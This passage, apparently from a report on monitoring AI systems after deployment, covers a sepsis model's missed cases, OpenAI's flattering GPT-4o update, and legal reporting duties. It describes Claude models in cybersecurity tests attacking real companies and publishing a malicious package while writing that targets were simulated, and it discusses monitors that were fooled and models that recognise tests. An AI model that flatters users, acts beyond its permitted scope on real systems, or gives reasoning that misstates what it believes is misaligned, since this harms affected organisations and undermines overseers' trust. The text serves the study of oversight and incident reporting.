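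An early outside evaluation found a fault of this kind in a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, which supplies the record systems of many US hospitals, had built the model, and hundreds of hospitals were using it. In 2021 Wong and colleagues at the University of Michigan published a comparison in *JAMA Internal Medicine* of the model's scores with what happened in 38,455 hospital stays. The chance that a random stay with sepsis had a higher score than a random stay without it was 0.63. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83. At the alert threshold they examined, the results were as follows:

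| | Sepsis | No sepsis |
|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 |

The model missed two thirds of the cases, and about seven of every eight patients it flagged did not have sepsis. Doctors could notice the false alarms, but a missed case produced no alert, and a late diagnosis of sepsis looks like bad luck rather than a model error. To measure both kinds of error, the researchers needed the model's scores, a diagnosis that didn't depend on the model, and the records of all patients, including those whose care had drawn no complaints. They didn't need to know how the model worked. The evaluation covered one university's hospitals, so the model may have done better or worse elsewhere.

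### OpenAI's flattering update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT, which made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. The company explained the failure a week later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy*. The update had done well in standard tests before release, and users in a small trial seemed to like it. Some expert testers had felt the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for flattery and released the update anyway.

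Within days users were posting examples of the model praising absurd business plans and approving of a decision to stop taking medication. By Sunday 27 April OpenAI had concluded that the update was a mistake. It changed the model's standing instructions that night to reduce the problem, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The trial before release monitored outcomes, in a sense, but it measured whether users were pleased, and flattery pleases people. More data of the same kind would have made the model look even better. OpenAI's early analysis also linked the problem to user approval. The update had added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which probably weakened another reward that had kept flattery in check.

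Users could see that ChatGPT had become too flattering because the change was sudden. Hundreds of millions of people used it every week, and many remembered how it had answered a few days earlier. If it had become slightly more flattering each month for two years, they would have had no such contrast to notice.

### Models that entered outside systems

In 2026, four incidents during tests at Anthropic affected real organisations. The company started looking for such cases on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed that its models had broken out of a test environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

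Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents within a day. In each exercise, a Claude model had to break into a fictional target and retrieve a hidden piece of information. The model was told it had no internet access, but an outside firm's test environment was connected by mistake. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company that shared its fictional target's name. Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, which 15 outside systems installed. An internal research model broke into systems unrelated to the exercise. Anthropic initially reached two of the three affected organisations, and neither had noticed anything.

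The search relied on an AI agent and missed some of the records. In August, staff gathering transcripts for the evaluator METR found a fourth incident, from January, involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6. The evidence had been in Anthropic's files for about seven months. The company then scanned roughly 481 million transcripts. An automatic filter picked out 9.2 million with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed those. The scan found the same four incidents and nothing else as serious. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) mentions a separate case in which testers at the UK AI Security Institute deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and then saw it take unauthorised actions.

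In July Anthropic judged its incidents to be closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because the models had reason to think that everything they reached was simulated. It was also somewhat encouraged that its newest model, the research model, had stopped when it recognised a real company. In September, after a longer investigation, Anthropic concluded that it had relied too heavily on what the models wrote about their own beliefs.

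The investigators showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the results of its actions one at a time, without the rest of the run. The copies judged that 79 per cent of the results came from real systems. During the incident itself, the model had clearly acknowledged this in its written reasoning for only 1 per cent of its actions. The investigators also replayed parts of the run with altered evidence. At one point, when the evidence included signs of a real system, the model wrote that its target might be real in about 88 per cent of replays, up from about 11 per cent, but it acted outside the exercise about as often as before. It abandoned its original plan only when the evidence included an explicit statement that the system was on the public internet.

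Replays also made the encouraging case less reassuring. When the investigators restarted the research model from the point where it had recognised the company, it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. Its restraint in the July account may have been luck, and nobody could have learned that from a single run.

These experiments resemble giving a patient the suspect drug again, and they don't require reading the model's weights. Examining the model's internal activity added less. Mythos 5's text referred to a simulation for 234 of its actions. For 44 of these (19 per cent), a verbal description of its activations contained a sign that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because the method used to write the descriptions can produce made-up details. It has more trust in the written reasoning and the models' answers to follow-up questions, although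 it found both unreliable in places.

One new monitor, which reads models' reasoning after the fact, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it accepted the model's argument that nothing was real. Other new monitors, which block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour in Anthropic's tests.

The company had found no sign of misalignment this severe in its audits before release. Staff had never tried an exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and could not be solved within its limits. In one they have since built, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, and two newer models did so about 30 per cent of the time. The newer models did so only after writing that the environment was simulated, which was true in this case. The result therefore does not show what they would do to a real system, a common problem with testing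 models that recognise tests. METR is to investigate all four incidents independently.

### Legal duties to monitor and report

Article 72 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, according to a written plan. Under Article 73, the provider must report serious incidents to the national authority. These include deaths, serious harm to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of EU laws that protect fundamental rights. The provider generally has 15 days to report after learning of an incident, but only 10 days for a death and 2 days for a widespread infringement or a disruption of critical infrastructure.

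Article 73 requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link between the system and the incident, or a reasonable likelihood of one. A doctor can report a suspected drug reaction on much less evidence. The higher threshold filters out irrelevant reports, but a provider that doesn't investigate may never have to report. For AI in medical devices, Article 73 covers only breaches of fundamental rights, because EU device law has its own reporting rules.

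Both articles formally began to apply on 2 August 2026. Like the right to an explanation in Article 86, however, they cover only high-risk systems, so it is doubtful whether they bind anyone before December 2027. Since August 2025, Article 55 has separately required developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office.

California's SB 53, in force since 1 January 2026, requires developers of the most powerful models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must report it to an appropriate authority within 24 hours. The public can also report incidents. The state can seek penalties of up to a million dollars per violation from the largest developers. The office must publish anonymised summaries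 each year from 2027, so no official statistics were available by late 2026.

The law defines these incidents narrowly, as injuries or deaths resulting from the theft of model weights or loss of control over a model, harm from a catastrophic risk, and cases in which a model deceives its developer to get around controls in a way that makes catastrophe materially more likely. Anthropic found no injuries and no attempt at concealment in its four incidents, so they don't appear to qualify, and neither does the release of the flattering version of GPT-4o. The public learned the details of these cases because Anthropic and OpenAI chose to publish them.

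### Harms that surface late or never

The longer a fault takes to notice, the more damage it does before anyone stops it. If a fault harms one person in every million uses and people use the system 10 million times a day, it harms ten people a day. A company that reacts in four days, as OpenAI did, limits the total to 40. Over 458 days, the typical time before a recalled AI device was recalled, the total would be 4,580. When the harm is irreversible, such as a death, monitoring protects only later users, and if a single failure could kill thousands, the first report would come too late to save them.

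Harms that develop slowly are even harder to observe. Sebin and Karaman Sebin (2026), in *From model failure to system harm*, note that researchers have barely measured long-term effects such as deskilling, in which doctors who rely on a system lose the ability to work without it. No single day's records would contain an event to report, and the loss might become visible only when the system failed.

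A harm can also be large in total but too thinly spread for anyone to see. Suppose that using a chatbot raises the share of people who develop depression in a year from 5 to 5.1 per cent. Among 100 million users that is 100,000 additional cases, but each looks like any other case of depression. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference $\delta$ when the ordinary rate is $p$, a study has to follow about

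$$n \approx \frac{2\,p(1-p)\,(1.96+0.84)^2}{\delta^2}$$

people in each of two groups. Here 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5 per cent risk of a false alarm and 0.84 to the 80 per cent chance of detection. With these figures, $n$ is about 745,000 users and as many comparable people who don't use the chatbot. If the chatbot instead caused one in 1,000 users an injury that never happens otherwise, following 3,000 users would give a 95 per cent chance of seeing at least one.

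Some harms go unreported because nobody connects them to AI, as when rejected job applicants don't know that an AI tool assessed them. Babic and colleagues describe doctors who find a triage tool useless and quietly ignore it. The doctors have no malfunction to report, so the regulator never learns that the tool doesn't work.

Monitoring outputs instead of outcomes gives earlier warning, but it can overstate harm. Sebin and Karaman Sebin cite two studies of a language model that advised staff in Kenyan clinics. In the first, reviewers judged that the model had given actively harmful advice in 115 of 1,469 consultations (7.8 per cent), and 67 of these recommendations ended up in the final notes. They also found 118 consultations in which the model had fully removed an existing risk. A later randomised trial with 9,691 patients found no significant difference in the rate of treatment failure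 after 14 days, and no serious harm was attributed to the model. Someone who had counted only the harmful advice would have expected worse outcomes than the trial found. However, 14 days is too short to reveal a missed cancer or a gradual loss of skill.

### Records and privacy

To trace a harm, investigators need to know what a person told the system, what it answered and what happened to the person afterwards. Conversations with a chatbot may include confessions, medical details and business secrets. Most of the transcripts that Anthropic searched for incidents came from its own tests and training. Running the same search over customers' conversations would require a machine to read the private messages of millions of people, nearly all of whom had done nothing wrong.

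Developers already monitor how customers use their systems to some extent. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations that the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026, including fraud, surveillance and cyberattacks. The company says it shared intelligence with authorities where appropriate. Few people would object to stopping fraud, but the same monitoring can also identify dissidents, and a government could demand that a company use it for that purpose.

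Balendran and colleagues suggest keeping sensitive reports in private databases, limiting access to the people who analyse them, and using techniques such as differential privacy. Differential privacy adds random noise to published totals so that nobody can tell whether a particular person's record is included. In a common version, the average size of the noise is $1/\varepsilon$, where a smaller $\varepsilon$ means stronger privacy. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, a published count is off by about ten on average, which hardly matters for 5,000 complaints but would hide three deaths. The method is therefore suitable for tracking common faults, but investigating a rare one requires the original records.

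Collecting less data protects privacy but can hide harm, as in the New York bias audits that lacked data on the race or sex of some applicants.

Organisations must also decide how long to keep records. Once the postponed rules apply, the AI Act will require providers and deployers of high-risk systems to keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law provides otherwise. That minimum would have been long enough for the GPT-4o update, but not for Anthropic's January incident or a device fault that came to light after 458 days. An organisation could keep full records for several years, encrypt them, and open them only when someone reports a serious harm. Keeping records longer lets investigators trace more delayed harms, but it also increases the number of people a leak would expose.
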